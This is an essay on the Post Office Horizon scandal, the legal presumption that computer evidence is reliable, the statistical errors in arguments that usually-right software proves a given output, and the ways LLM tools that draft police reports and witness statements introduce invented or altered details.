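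Fujitsu also kept two sets of fault records, one of individual problems that branches had reported and one of known errors. The Post Office had a contractual right to see both but, as far as the Court of Appeal could discover, disclosed neither to any of the 42 defendants whose appeals the court heard. It also failed to tell Misra's lawyers about the receipts and payments mismatch bug, which it had discussed with Fujitsu shortly before her trial. The bug could not have caused her shortfall, because it affected only Horizon Online and her branch had used the older version. Disclosure would still have helped her, because it would have shown that Horizon could lose track of money and that Fujitsu and the Post Office had not told the affected branches.

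Her expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, wrote six reports. He had so little information about what had gone wrong in Horizon that he had to offer hypotheses: the screen layout might lead staff to enter the wrong data, the system might fail to process some transactions, or the Callendar Square bug might have affected West Byfleet. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, responded for the prosecution. He ruled out the Callendar Square bug and rejected most of the other suggestions. He conceded that he could not exclude errors in the system, but said they could not account for losses of this size.

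Both men gave evidence to the jury in October 2010. The prosecution barrister argued that Misra would have noticed any real problem with the computer. The Law Commission had made much the same mistake in the 1990s, when it relied on the remark that most computer errors are immediately detectable. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money, and asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, "fundamentally robust and reliable". They convicted her, and she received 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had asked the court three times, before and during the trial, to stop the case because of missing disclosure, and it had refused each time.

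The day after the verdict, a senior Post Office lawyer reported that the prosecution team had managed to "destroy" an unprecedented attack on Horizon. He hoped the case would deter other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

Jenkins kept providing statements for prosecutions. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, reviewed several from the previous nine months. In most, Jenkins ended by saying he fully believed Horizon would "accurately record all data that is submitted to it". Clarke pointed out that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had mentioned neither. He advised the Post Office not to use Jenkins as a witness again. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the Post Office had ever properly treated Jenkins as an independent expert, or whether any witness had lied. It held the Post Office responsible for the disclosure failures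 either way.

### Lee Castleton's civil case

The Post Office sued Lee Castleton instead of prosecuting him. His branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, began showing shortfalls in early 2004, which reached about £25,000 within three months. He rang the helplines dozens of times, suspected the computer was at fault and refused to pay. When the case reached the High Court in December 2006, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself.

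In a civil case the claimant normally has to prove its claim. But the judge ruled that Castleton had to prove the branch's accounts wrong because he had signed them, as he had to do to keep trading. He needed to identify an error in a system that he could see only from the counter, while Fujitsu held the fault records and employed the people who could interpret them. One of these employees, Anne Chambers, testified that she had found no sign of a computer problem at his branch. The judge accepted her evidence and concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real.

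Castleton had no real means of testing what Chambers said. The judge had a confident engineer, a set of signed accounts and a defendant who could only insist that the figures made no sense, so his decision is understandable. The Post Office had every reason to prefer this kind of case, and it could later use the judgment against anyone else who blamed Horizon.

The judgment left him with a debt of £309,807, according to figures in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Castleton (Appellant/Claimant) and Post Office Limited and another (Respondent/Defendant)* (2026). Judging by the size of the original claim, most of the debt was the Post Office's legal costs. He went bankrupt, and a court annulled the bankruptcy in January 2023. In 2026 he was in litigation with the Post Office again, appealing against an order to split the trial of a new claim.

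### What the courts found

Castleton was one of 555 claimants in *Bates v Post Office*, the group action that finally examined the system. The parties settled at the end of 2019, shortly before Mr Justice Fraser delivered his sixth judgment, known as "Horizon Issues". He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects. He called the original Horizon "not remotely robust". He found Horizon Online somewhat better, but said that until February 2017 it did not justify the confidence the Post Office regularly expressed in it. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

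He found a material risk that Horizon had caused the claimants' shortfalls, though he did not decide that a bug had caused every one. That risk is enough to make a criminal conviction very doubtful if there is no other evidence that money is missing.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal applied these findings to 42 convictions and quashed 39 of them. In each of the 39 cases, Horizon's data was the only evidence of a shortfall and the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose properly. The court held that the defendants could not have had a fair trial. It also held that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the conscience of the court, which is a much rarer finding and one the Post Office had conceded in only four cases. The other three appeals failed because the court decided those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

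The appeal judges had documents that Mr Justice Fraser had not seen. After Clarke told the Post Office to collect information about Horizon's faults in one place, staff set up a weekly conference call. Clarke then heard that someone had ordered the minutes destroyed, and that staff had been advised they need not disclose anything left out of the minutes. He wrote again to explain that this was wrong, and that deliberately failing to keep such records could be a serious crime.

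An internal report from August 2010, two months before Misra's trial, helps explain why nobody had investigated Horizon. In it, Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, considered whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". The Post Office did not appoint outside investigators until 2012.

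### The 2024 Act and the inquiry

Further appeals followed slowly. Some people had died, some had lost their papers and others wanted nothing more to do with courts. According to *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024), more than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. This total includes Horizon cases brought by the CPS and other authorities as well as the Post Office's own prosecutions.

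Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which took effect in May 2024. It automatically quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions. The alleged offence had to be theft, fraud, false accounting or a similar offence, committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 in connection with a post office business that was using Horizon at the time. The prosecutor had to be the Post Office or one of the main public prosecutors. The Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered and upheld, and prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. Scotland passed its own Act. Some guilty people probably benefited, since nobody examined the cases individually, but ministers judged this better than making hundreds of innocent people wait. The Act did not change the presumption that computer evidence is reliable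 for future defendants.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, began in 2020. Its original terms of reference excluded the Post Office's prosecutions, but it later examined them in detail. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the scandal's effects on sub-postmasters. Sir Wyn reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. It is still uncertain whether anybody will face trial. Police said at the end of November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

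### How much did the presumption contribute?

The Court of Appeal blamed the unfairness of the 39 prosecutions on the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure, and did not mention the presumption in its explanation. It did say the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", but it attributed this to the Post Office representing Horizon as reliable and rejecting any suggestion that it was not.

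The evidence suggests that the Post Office's failure to disclose the fault records was the most important cause of the convictions. Even with the presumption in place, disclosure would have given a defendant the evidence she needed to rebut it. The judges thought that with full disclosure none of these prosecutions would have taken the course it did.

Elkington argues that keeping section 69 in force would have made no difference if the Post Office had still disclosed as little as it did, because the House of Lords had made the section so easy to satisfy. The cases largely support her. Fujitsu's staff were already supplying the kind of assurance that the section required. In the case against Hughie Thomas, one of them stated that none of his 13 calls to the helpdesk concerned a fault that would affect Horizon's integrity. Jenkins's usual closing sentence read almost like a section 69 certificate.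 At Misra's trial the prosecution went further than the section would have required by calling an engineer, whom the defence could cross-examine with the help of its own expert, and the jury still convicted her.

Elkington's conclusion may be slightly too strong. Gail Ward and Julian Wilson, among others, pleaded guilty in cases where the Post Office seems not to have obtained the underlying data at all. A requirement to produce a certificate would at least have forced the Post Office to find someone willing to sign. Knowingly signing a false certificate was an offence, so an engineer who knew about the bugs might have refused to sign or added the kind of qualification the defence lacked. This might have saved a few people, but it is hard to believe that it would have saved hundreds, since a person could honestly certify that a system was working without knowing what his colleagues had found.

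The presumption also made it easier not to investigate. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable will probably ask the supplier about known faults, and must then consider disclosing the answer. The Post Office could obtain convictions without asking, and Ismay's report shows that it understood the danger of finding out. So the presumption and the failures of disclosure were not entirely separate causes. Elkington, who treats disclosure as the remedy, passes over this a little quickly, because disclosure only brings out what a prosecutor already has or looks for.

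Private prosecution made this worse. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had a commercial interest in defending Horizon. The appeal judges were not persuaded that it prosecuted to profit from confiscation or compensation orders, but they concluded that its own interests had influenced how it investigated cases and disclosed evidence. An independent prosecutor might have been more sceptical, but the CPS, which was independent of the Post Office, also secured convictions based on Horizon.

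Misleading evidence from Fujitsu probably mattered most in contested cases, the only ones in which anybody seriously tested Horizon. Khayyam Ishaq's lawyers challenged the system from the beginning and asked for records of its malfunctions. Jenkins defended it in a statement, a judge refused the application for further disclosure, and Ishaq changed his plea to guilty in March 2013. For people who pleaded guilty early, fear of prison and the conditions the Post Office attached to their pleas probably mattered more.

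Abolishing the presumption would also have left people's trust in computers largely intact. Janet Skinner, a sub-postmistress in Hull, thought one of her staff must have taken the money, because such a large sum "just doesn't go missing". The judges who turned down applications for disclosure may have reasoned similarly. Most people in these cases, including several of the defendants, already believed that computers were reliable, and the presumption made that belief a legal rule.

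### Capture

The Post Office was prosecuting people over suspect software while section 69 was still in force, so those cases are a real test of what the section could do. Before Horizon, some branches kept their accounts with a program called Capture. The consultancy Kroll investigated Capture for the government and found a reasonable likelihood that it could create shortfalls, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases back to the appeal courts.

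Steve Marston, a sub-postmaster in Bury, had run his branch since 1973. He installed Capture in 1996 under pressure from a manager, and large unexplained shortfalls soon followed. He assumed the mistakes were his own, spent about £23,000 of his savings covering them and eventually inflated his cash figures. He pleaded guilty to theft and false accounting on advice that this might keep him out of prison. Because he pleaded guilty, the prosecution did not have to prove anything about the computer, so section 69 gave him no practical help.

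Patricia Owen denied the Post Office's allegation that she had manipulated Capture's accounts to inflate her claims for pension and benefit payments. In 1997 her solicitors commissioned a report from a computing consultancy, which identified several faults that users would not necessarily notice. The report left her better equipped to defend herself than almost any Horizon defendant, but a court convicted her of five counts of theft in 1998. The CCRC records that judges twice refused her permission to appeal. She died in 2003.

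Owen's is only one case, and section 69 may hardly have applied to it, because the Post Office was alleging that she had falsified her accounts, not relying on them as true. But her conviction is still evidence that keeping section 69 would not by itself have protected sub-postmasters from faulty software.

The CCRC sent Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025 and Marston's in March 2026. By then it had received 37 applications about pre-Horizon convictions, had rejected eight and was still reviewing 25. It had also referred the conviction of Gareth Snow, a sub-postmaster in Denbighshire, which involved a third Post Office system, used for automatic payments. Robinson (2026) reported for Sky News, in *Post Office to oppose second Capture scandal case at Court of Appeal*, that the Post Office is opposing both appeals. The Post Office told Computer Weekly that its role was to assist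 the court and that the decision was entirely for the judges.

According to Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*, both sides had until 2 October 2026 to file their papers for a three-day hearing, but the three judges had trouble finding a week when they were all free. The CCRC referred a third Capture conviction in November. None of the headlines NewsNow had gathered by 1 December mentioned a ruling on any of the three convictions.

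## Does software that is usually right make a particular output trustworthy?

Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, and nobody complained about the great majority of the accounts it produced. The Post Office treated that record as a reason to believe the figure for any one branch. But a good overall record is poor evidence about the figures used in court, because prosecutors bring a branch's figure to court only when it shows money missing.

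### Dormant faults

Ladkin and colleagues, four specialists in software dependability, distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a mistake in the software that remains until somebody corrects it. A failure is an occasion when the software does the wrong thing. A fault causes a failure only under a particular combination of inputs and conditions, and until then the program behaves as if the fault did not exist. For example, most branches could use Horizon for years without encountering the Dalmellington bug, because it seems to have affected only outreach branches.

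Nearly all software contains faults. Ladkin and colleagues quote an estimate of around 30 in every thousand lines of commercial code, and one per thousand is world class even for systems on which lives depend. Many of these faults hardly ever cause a failure. In a 1984 study, Edward Adams used records from thousands of IBM computers to estimate how often each known fault caused a failure. In each of nine products, about a third of the faults would individually cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. He could detect these faults only because so many computers ran the same software.

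A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of operation hardly matters to the owner of one computer. But the Post Office had an average of 13,560 branches. If each branch counts as one computer, the fault would occur somewhere in the network two or three times a year. The affected sub-postmaster would then be reporting something that almost nobody else had seen.

Adams's data are old. Ladkin and colleagues think testers could now find the most frequent faults he recorded in a day by running the software on 1,000 cheap computers. They expect the rarer ones to remain, but they base this on their own experience rather than newer figures. They also cite a mathematical result showing that if a system has run for a given period and never failed, its chance of running as long again without a failure is only about even.

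When software does fail, people may blame the user. Ladkin and colleagues describe a Welsh case, *R v Cahill; R v Pugh*, in which prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records because the records did not match the hospital's computer data. The computer data had been wrong without anyone noticing, and the trial collapsed when a technician from the system's manufacturer admitted what had caused the mismatch.

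The computer experts on both sides of the *Bates* litigation agreed that many bugs can have the same effects as user error. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, concluded that Fujitsu regularly recorded user error as a catch-all explanation unless somebody ruled it out. A company that does this will record a low failure rate even if its software fails often.

For these reasons Ladkin and colleagues reject both section 69 and the presumption. Section 69 required proof that the computer was operating properly. If that means proving every operation correct, nobody can do it for a large system, because the proof would require mathematical methods that most of the software industry has never adopted. The presumption is too lax, because it lets a court treat the absence of any known fault as a sign that no fault existed.

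Ladkin and colleagues' criticism of section 69 applies more to its wording than to how courts used it. Judges who accepted a store detective's word about a till were not asking for mathematical proof. Their criticism of the presumption is stronger, because courts do apply the presumption to large systems. They would have a court assume that any software contains faults and ask how likely it is that an error materially affected the particular piece of evidence.

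### An illustrative example

That likelihood can be very different from the system's overall failure rate, as an invented example shows. Its numbers are not estimates for Horizon.

Suppose 10,000 branches each produce accounts every month, or 120,000 sets a year. In 1 in 2,000 sets, or 60 a year, the software shows a large shortfall when no money is missing. In 1 in 4,000, or 30 a year, somebody has stolen a large sum. Nothing else causes large shortfalls, and investigators find all 90 shortfalls.

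A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that this software avoids large false shortfalls 99.95% of the time. Yet 60 of the 90 accounts with a large shortfall belong to branches where nobody stole anything. If the prosecutor charged all 90 managers based only on the figures, two thirds of the defendants would be innocent.

The 99.95% figure describes all the accounts, including 119,910 that nobody will take to court, but the jury needs to know about the other 90. By charging only people whose accounts show a shortfall, the prosecutor has selected nearly every case in which the software went badly wrong and left out nearly every case in which it worked. An honest manager has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having an account that shows a large shortfall, but a manager whose account shows one has a 2 in 3 chance of being honest. Confusing these two probabilities is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy.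 Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) gives medical examples of this mistake, in which people misread a test result because they ignore how common the disease is.

If theft were ten times as common and the software equally reliable, there would be 300 thefts and still 60 false shortfalls, so one in six of the accused would be innocent. If theft were a tenth as common, there would be 3 thefts and 60 false shortfalls, and about 95% of the accused would be innocent. The innocent share depends on how often the software produces a false shortfall compared with how often people steal. At the original rate of theft, making the software ten times better would also reduce that share to one in six, which is still an alarming proportion of people to send to prison.

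Real shortfalls can have causes other than theft, such as a clerk handing a customer too much cash, so theft is a less likely explanation than the example suggests. Nobody has reliable rates for Horizon. Mr Justice Fraser pointed out that a proper calculation would need the total number of bugs, how often each one occurred and how much each incident cost. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, also thought there was too little data to estimate the probabilities, and in *Post Office Horizon System* (2021) he called the statistical arguments on both sides "very dodgy".

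Horizon produced about 3 million sets of monthly accounts. If only one in every 3,000 had shown a large false shortfall, there would have been about 1,000 false shortfalls, roughly the number of people convicted.

### Dr Worden's 50,000 bugs

In the *Bates* litigation, the Post Office's computer expert used Horizon's good overall record to argue that bugs could not explain most of the claimants' shortfalls. Dr Robert Worden had a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and decades of experience with databases. His calculation went like this:

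1. An average of 13,560 branches over 19 years produced about 3 million sets of monthly accounts.
2. The claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average branch, so a bug was less likely to strike them. He allowed for this by raising the 3 million to about 8 million.
3. Suppose a bug struck 16 times in Horizon's life and cost about £1,000 each time. The chance that it struck a given claimant's branch in a given month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
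4. For there to be even a one-in-ten chance that some such bug had struck that branch that month, Horizon would need 50,000 of them.

Worden wrote that no commercial system could go live with 50,000 serious bugs, and that the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon without them.

Mr Justice Fraser called Worden's method "wholly flawed". Worden had calculated the odds for a branch and month picked at random, but the claimants were not a random sample of sub-postmasters. They had joined the case because they believed Horizon had produced false shortfalls in their accounts. In *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, Jeremy Dawson, a retired mathematician who also studied law, calls Worden's approach an elementary blunder and compares it to telling a murder jury that the defendant is almost certainly innocent because the annual homicide rate is only 1 in 100,000.

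Worden argued under cross-examination that the claimants had selected themselves years after their losses, and that this could not have caused Horizon to "rain bugs on them". That is true, but it does not justify the calculation. Dawson replies that suspecting a man of murder does not cause him to have committed one either. Learning that a branch had an unexplained shortfall changes the odds that a bug affected it, even though it doesn't change what happened.

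Worden could have made the better argument that reporting a shortfall does not show that a bug caused it, because theft by staff and clerks' mistakes also cause shortfalls. But to find the most likely cause, he needed to compare how often bugs caused shortfalls with how often theft and mistakes did, and he calculated only the chance of a bug. A £1,000 theft at a given branch in a given month is also very unlikely, so the same reasoning would have cleared almost everyone the Post Office accused of theft.

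The judge also objected that bugs did not strike at random. For example, one affected only foreign exchange transactions, so a branch that handled none was safe from it. The Post Office's barrister compared bugs to lightning, which hits few people but follows the law of averages. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, replied that lightning would hardly ever strike the same person five times, which is how often he thought the Dalmellington bug had hit one branch.

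Worden had also assumed that Horizon had a good service record, which the trial was supposed to establish. The Dalmellington bug, for example, went undiscovered for five years, and during that time anyone using his method would have dismissed a true complaint from any branch the bug affected.

Worden also had not considered where the missing money might have gone, though he accepted that money missing from one account has to appear somewhere else. The Post Office kept unexplained surpluses in a suspense account and could credit them to its own profits after three years. Some of that money might have belonged to sub-postmasters. The judge thought Worden's omission was serious enough by itself to undermine the statistical evidence.

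He called the analysis a slightly more sophisticated way of stating that Horizon was "mostly right, most of the time". He wrote that a court should instead look at the branch and period in dispute, and weigh the evidence for and against a bug and for other causes of the discrepancy. He also said he would not have let either side call a statistician. That was reasonable when so many of the necessary figures were missing, but a competent statistician could have explained the selection error in a few minutes.

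### When it is reasonable to rely on a computer

Most computer evidence is routine and correct. Even Stephen Mason, a leading critic of the presumption, calls courts' reliance on output from electronic devices "complete and unremarkable" in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). For example, a defendant who agrees that she made a phone call has no reason to dispute the log.

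The selection problem is serious when the disputed output is the only sign of a crime. Corroboration can change the odds considerably. In the illustrative example, suppose investigators check the managers' bank accounts and find large unexplained deposits for 20 of the 30 thieves and 2 of the 60 innocent managers. Of the 22 managers with such deposits, 20 are guilty, compared with one in three before the check. That is still not enough to convict any of them without further evidence. Of the 68 without such deposits, 58 are innocent, so a prosecutor who looks for corroboration and finds none should become more doubtful about the computer's output.

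Corroboration helps only if it does not depend on the same software. Prosecutors in the Horizon cases had several pieces of evidence that seemed to corroborate the shortfall. The auditors' cash count was independent of Horizon, but it established only how much money was in the branch, and the amount that should have been there still came from Horizon. The sub-postmaster's signed accounts repeated the same figure. *Computer says 'guilty'* (Green, 2021) quotes a speech in which the barrister Paul Marshall said that in almost all these cases the Horizon shortfall was the only evidence against the defendant.

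Checking Horizon's output against other records could expose some of its errors. A record of how much cash a van had delivered could have exposed the Dalmellington bug. At a branch in Lepton in 2012, the Post Office's management data indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied making the reversal, and brought in a forensic accountant. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu then examined the underlying audit data and found that the sub-postmaster was right. Mr Justice Fraser noted that if the man had paid without disputing the reversal, the Post Office would have kept money it was not entitled to.

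The kind of output also matters. Ladkin and colleagues contrast a single number in a spreadsheet, which a faulty formula can easily get wrong, with a long and coherent chain of emails, which a computer error could hardly create. But a person can still forge emails. Mason cites *R v Mawji*, in which other evidence supported the emails, and *Cole v Carpenter*, in which forensic analysis showed that an alleged exchange was not genuine. It is reasonable to rely on a computer record when nobody disputes it, or when independent evidence supports the disputed part.

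### What changes with an LLM

An accounting program has a right answer for any set of transactions. If Horizon produced a false shortfall, something had gone wrong, such as a fault in the code, a bad input or outside interference. An expert with enough access could in principle find the cause. Proof that nothing had gone wrong would have been good evidence that the figure was true.

Proof that an LLM was working properly does not establish that its output is true, because an LLM can write a false sentence without malfunctioning. If an LLM-written police report states that a man slammed a door, an engineer could truthfully testify that every part of the system had worked, and the jury would still not know whether the man slammed the door or the wind blew it shut.

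Such testimony could still rule out ordinary faults in the surrounding software, such as a transcript that stopped halfway through or a recording filed under the wrong case. But it would not rule out errors the model makes when working normally.

Comparing outputs to catch errors also works less well for LLMs than for conventional computing. In the 1990s, a mathematics professor discovered a fault in Intel's Pentium chip because a new computer gave slightly different results from his older ones. If two computers give different answers to the same sum, at least one is wrong. But an LLM can write two different reports from the same recording without any malfunction. A disagreement between the reports about who threw the first punch is a useful warning, but if they agree, both may contain the same mistake.

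The email example that Ladkin and colleagues published in 2020 is out of date in one respect. They could reasonably treat length and coherence as signs that a text had not come from a computer error, but LLMs now routinely produce long, coherent text, including convincing email chains. A court can therefore no longer infer from a document's coherence that people wrote it or that the events it describes took place.

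Selection also applies to the sentences within a report. A police report might contain 99 accurate sentences and one on which the case depends. The defendant disputes that sentence because it incriminates her, and she might do so even if it were true. Neither her objection nor the accuracy of the other 99 sentences proves whether the model invented it, however rarely the model makes mistakes.

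## How do LLMs write police records, and where do errors enter?

A police report that starts as a body-camera recording goes through at least two programs and several people before a court relies on it. Each step can lose or add information, and a later reader usually sees only the final text.

### The tools in use

The best-known tool is Draft One, from Axon, an American company that also sells body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and an LLM based on OpenAI's technology turns the transcript into a draft report. By January 2026, police departments from San Francisco to Georgia were trying such tools, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). A cheaper rival, Code Four, uses the video as well as the audio. Some officers use free chatbots, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.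 In Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police recently finished a pilot in which a customised version of ChatGPT drafted reports, according to Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026).

British forces have been more cautious with Draft One. In June 2026, Essex and Kent Police were testing it on officers' own arrest statements and for reviewing digital material, but had not yet used it in a live case, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026), from a panel that advises on data projects in Essex. Hertfordshire Constabulary started with a harder task, using a tool called ADA to turn video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), by two Open University researchers, assessed the first version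 and is the most detailed public account of how such a tool goes wrong.

Other officers have used Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant not designed to produce evidence. West Midlands Police used it for intelligence about football fans, and a Derbyshire detective is under investigation for allegedly using it in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

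These uses will probably multiply. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) expect a planned national rollout to speed up British forces' adoption of LLMs. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, March 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to LLMs within five years. The tasks range from answering an officer's questions about policy to writing the case summary that helps a prosecutor decide whether to charge someone, and many are already being trialled.

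### From the doorstep to the draft

In the doorstep argument described earlier, a man mutters something and the wind blows a door shut. The responding officer wears a camera, and her department uses a tool that, like Draft One, works from audio alone.

An audio recording misses what nobody says aloud, such as a bruise or a clenched fist. In the doorstep case, it picks up the bang but not the fact that nobody was near the door. Hertfordshire officers learned to describe what they could see, saying, for example, "I can see you've got a bruise", so that ADA would include it. When Essex Police ran 20 old cases through Draft One, the drafts left out exhibit references and details about victims and witnesses that nobody had spoken on the recording.

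The microphone also picks up sounds that have nothing to do with the incident. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reports that in December 2025 a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, said a report-writing program had written that an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. But Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) says the city's police chief told the council a similar story in late October, apparently before Heber City had started its own trials. He had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan. KSL's *AI revolution* lists West Jordan among several Utah departments that piloted Draft One. In the chief's version, *Harry Potter* was on and a magic book also granted wishes. There may have been two such reports, or one story that changed as people repeated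 it.

The chief recalled thinking the report looked like an officer's work until he reached the part about the frog. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have added a threat or a confession, and nobody would have found it absurd.

Speech recognition software then turns the sound into words and assigns the words to speakers. One lost word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If the wind covers "never", then "I never pushed her" becomes "I pushed her". If the software attributes a neighbour's words to the suspect, he may appear to confess. Calder and colleagues warn that these tools may misrepresent people who speak in local dialect, have communication difficulties or speak English as a second language. Some systems use an LLM to tidy the transcript, which can introduce errors if developers have not adapted the LLM for that job.

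Early ADA transcripts contained words that no witness had spoken, including the name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav. ADA also replaced swear words with asterisks. A witness statement has to include the swear words, because the exact wording of a threat or insult can be part of the offence. The developers soon fixed these faults, but the fixes caused new ones.

Even an accurate transcript can be ambiguous. The Denver newspaper Westword points out that a suspect who says "yeah" may be admitting something or just showing that he is listening. It also asks how an LLM would interpret a sarcastic "Yeah right, I killed him". A listener can often tell from the tone what the suspect means, but the transcript does not preserve tone.

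The LLM receives the transcript and a prompt, which tells it what to write. In a specialised tool, the supplier normally writes most of the prompt. Axon says it has set up its model to minimise speculation. With Copilot, the officer writes the prompt and can slant the result. In *R v Gibson*, a 2026 appeal against a sentence, it emerged that an officer had asked Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*).

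Then the LLM writes the draft. ADA's developers and users kept a log of details it had invented. One draft had the witness describing a woman "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. Another gave 18:00 as the time of a threat, although the witness had mentioned no time. A third stated that the weather had been clear and that nothing had obstructed the witness's view.

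This last invention is especially dangerous because how well a witness could see affects how far a court can trust an identification. British police routinely record this, and the model had probably learned that a witness statement should include a sentence about visibility, so it made one up. A careful officer would want such a sentence, so it would make the statement look more thorough.

Rewording can be just as serious. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print disguised extracts from two statements based on the same interview, one by ADA and one by an officer. In the officer's version, the man pinned the witness down by putting his hands around her neck, but did not squeeze. In ADA's version, he assaulted her "by attempting to strangle me". ADA's wording adds an intent, which could affect the charge. In the officer's version, he knocked the phone out of her hand during a 999 call, while in ADA's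 he took it and disconnected the call. The officer's statement gives the dates of both incidents, but ADA's gives only the days of the week.

The officer could also have misheard or simplified, so his version isn't necessarily correct. Only the interview itself could show whether the man knocked the phone away or took it.

### From the draft to the courtroom

The officer now edits the draft. Draft One inserts prompts for details such as a suspect's appearance, and she has to deal with each one before she can continue. She can add that the door blew shut by itself, but reading the draft could also influence what she remembers. David Ferguson, who runs an association of defence lawyers in Utah, told the Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations into their own memories, and that an officer could do the same with an AI draft. If he is right, she might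 later testify sincerely that she remembers the man slamming the door.

Even an accurate draft can include details the officer does not remember. Fortune (2024) reported on a police sergeant in Oklahoma City whose AI draft, produced in eight seconds, included the colour of the suspects' car. Another officer had mentioned the colour, but the sergeant did not remember hearing it. He was delighted, and the detail could well have helped the investigation. But Draft One's standard declaration has the officer state that the report accurately represents his recollection and that he is willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer who signs it is therefore vouching for things he may not remember. Departments can also reword the declaration or switch it off.

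In Hertfordshire, both the officer and the witness had to approve the statement, which declared the use of AI. One officer thought this made misrepresentation very unlikely. The witness is the best person to spot an invented description, but she may be distressed and may accept odd wording because it came from the police. Officers noticed words in ADA's drafts, such as "insidious", that the witness had not used.

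Once the officer has signed the report, supervisors and prosecutors use it. Heber City's chief expects supervisors and the records department to catch faulty reports. They can spot a missing date, but they cannot tell whether the man slammed the door unless they were at the incident or play the recording. Prosecutors generally work from what the police send them.

An error can then spread to other documents. Calder and colleagues describe how a false detail in a witness statement could enter the case summary, perhaps because a second LLM wrote the summary from the statement. If the defendant pleads guilty, no witness testifies at a trial, and the judge or magistrates may base the sentence on the summary. Guilty pleas resolve 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court, according to figures Calder and colleagues cite.

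These errors can also help guilty people. If the householder tells the court that the wind shut the door, the defence will ask why she signed a statement saying otherwise, and may persuade the court to doubt the rest of her evidence, even where it is true. Calder and colleagues also foresee that an LLM could make several officers' statements nearly identical, and that the defence could then suggest collusion. A less attentive court might instead mistake the similarity for corroboration.

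### The match that never took place

Some AI-written records have no source recording. Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police submitted intelligence to support banning the visiting club's fans. The intelligence described an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

Calder and colleagues quote a letter of 12 January 2026 in which the force's chief constable told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the error came from Copilot. He had previously understood that the force found the match through Google alone. So the force did not at first know how the false information had entered its intelligence.

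This error should have been easy to catch, since anyone could have looked for a result or a match report. But nobody seems to have done so until the nonexistent match had contributed to a decision affecting thousands of people. A false sentence about a private conversation would be much harder to catch, because there would be no press coverage to check it against.

### How often are the drafts wrong?

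There seems to be no published error rate for AI-written police records that a court could reasonably rely on. The available studies are small, cover early versions of the software, or measure something other than whether the records are true.

In the largest British test, in Essex and Kent, 82 testers worked with 560 AI-written reports. The forces told the ethics committee that transcription accuracy had risen from 70% to 93% as Axon responded to their feedback. The minutes contain no definition of accuracy. If it means the share of words the software got right, the transcript of a ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute would still contain about 100 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" or a wrong name can change the meaning of what someone said in a police interview.

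The minutes give no overall count of errors in the 560 reports. A major crime team noticed no hallucinations. The reviewers of the 20 old cases noticed none either, but they did find omissions. The lack of hallucinations is encouraging, but the sample of old cases is small. A tool that invented something in one report out of ten would still produce 20 reports without inventions about 12% of the time. The result also depends on how carefully the reviewers compared each draft with the recording.

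In Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared 14 statements by ADA with eight by officers. ADA's statements averaged about four grammatical errors each, compared with nearly nine in the officers'. They were also harder to read, scoring 53 on a standard readability scale, compared with 63 for the officers'. Software that classifies writing styles labelled ADA's statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers'. Most of the statements came from test transcripts, and none from a live case.

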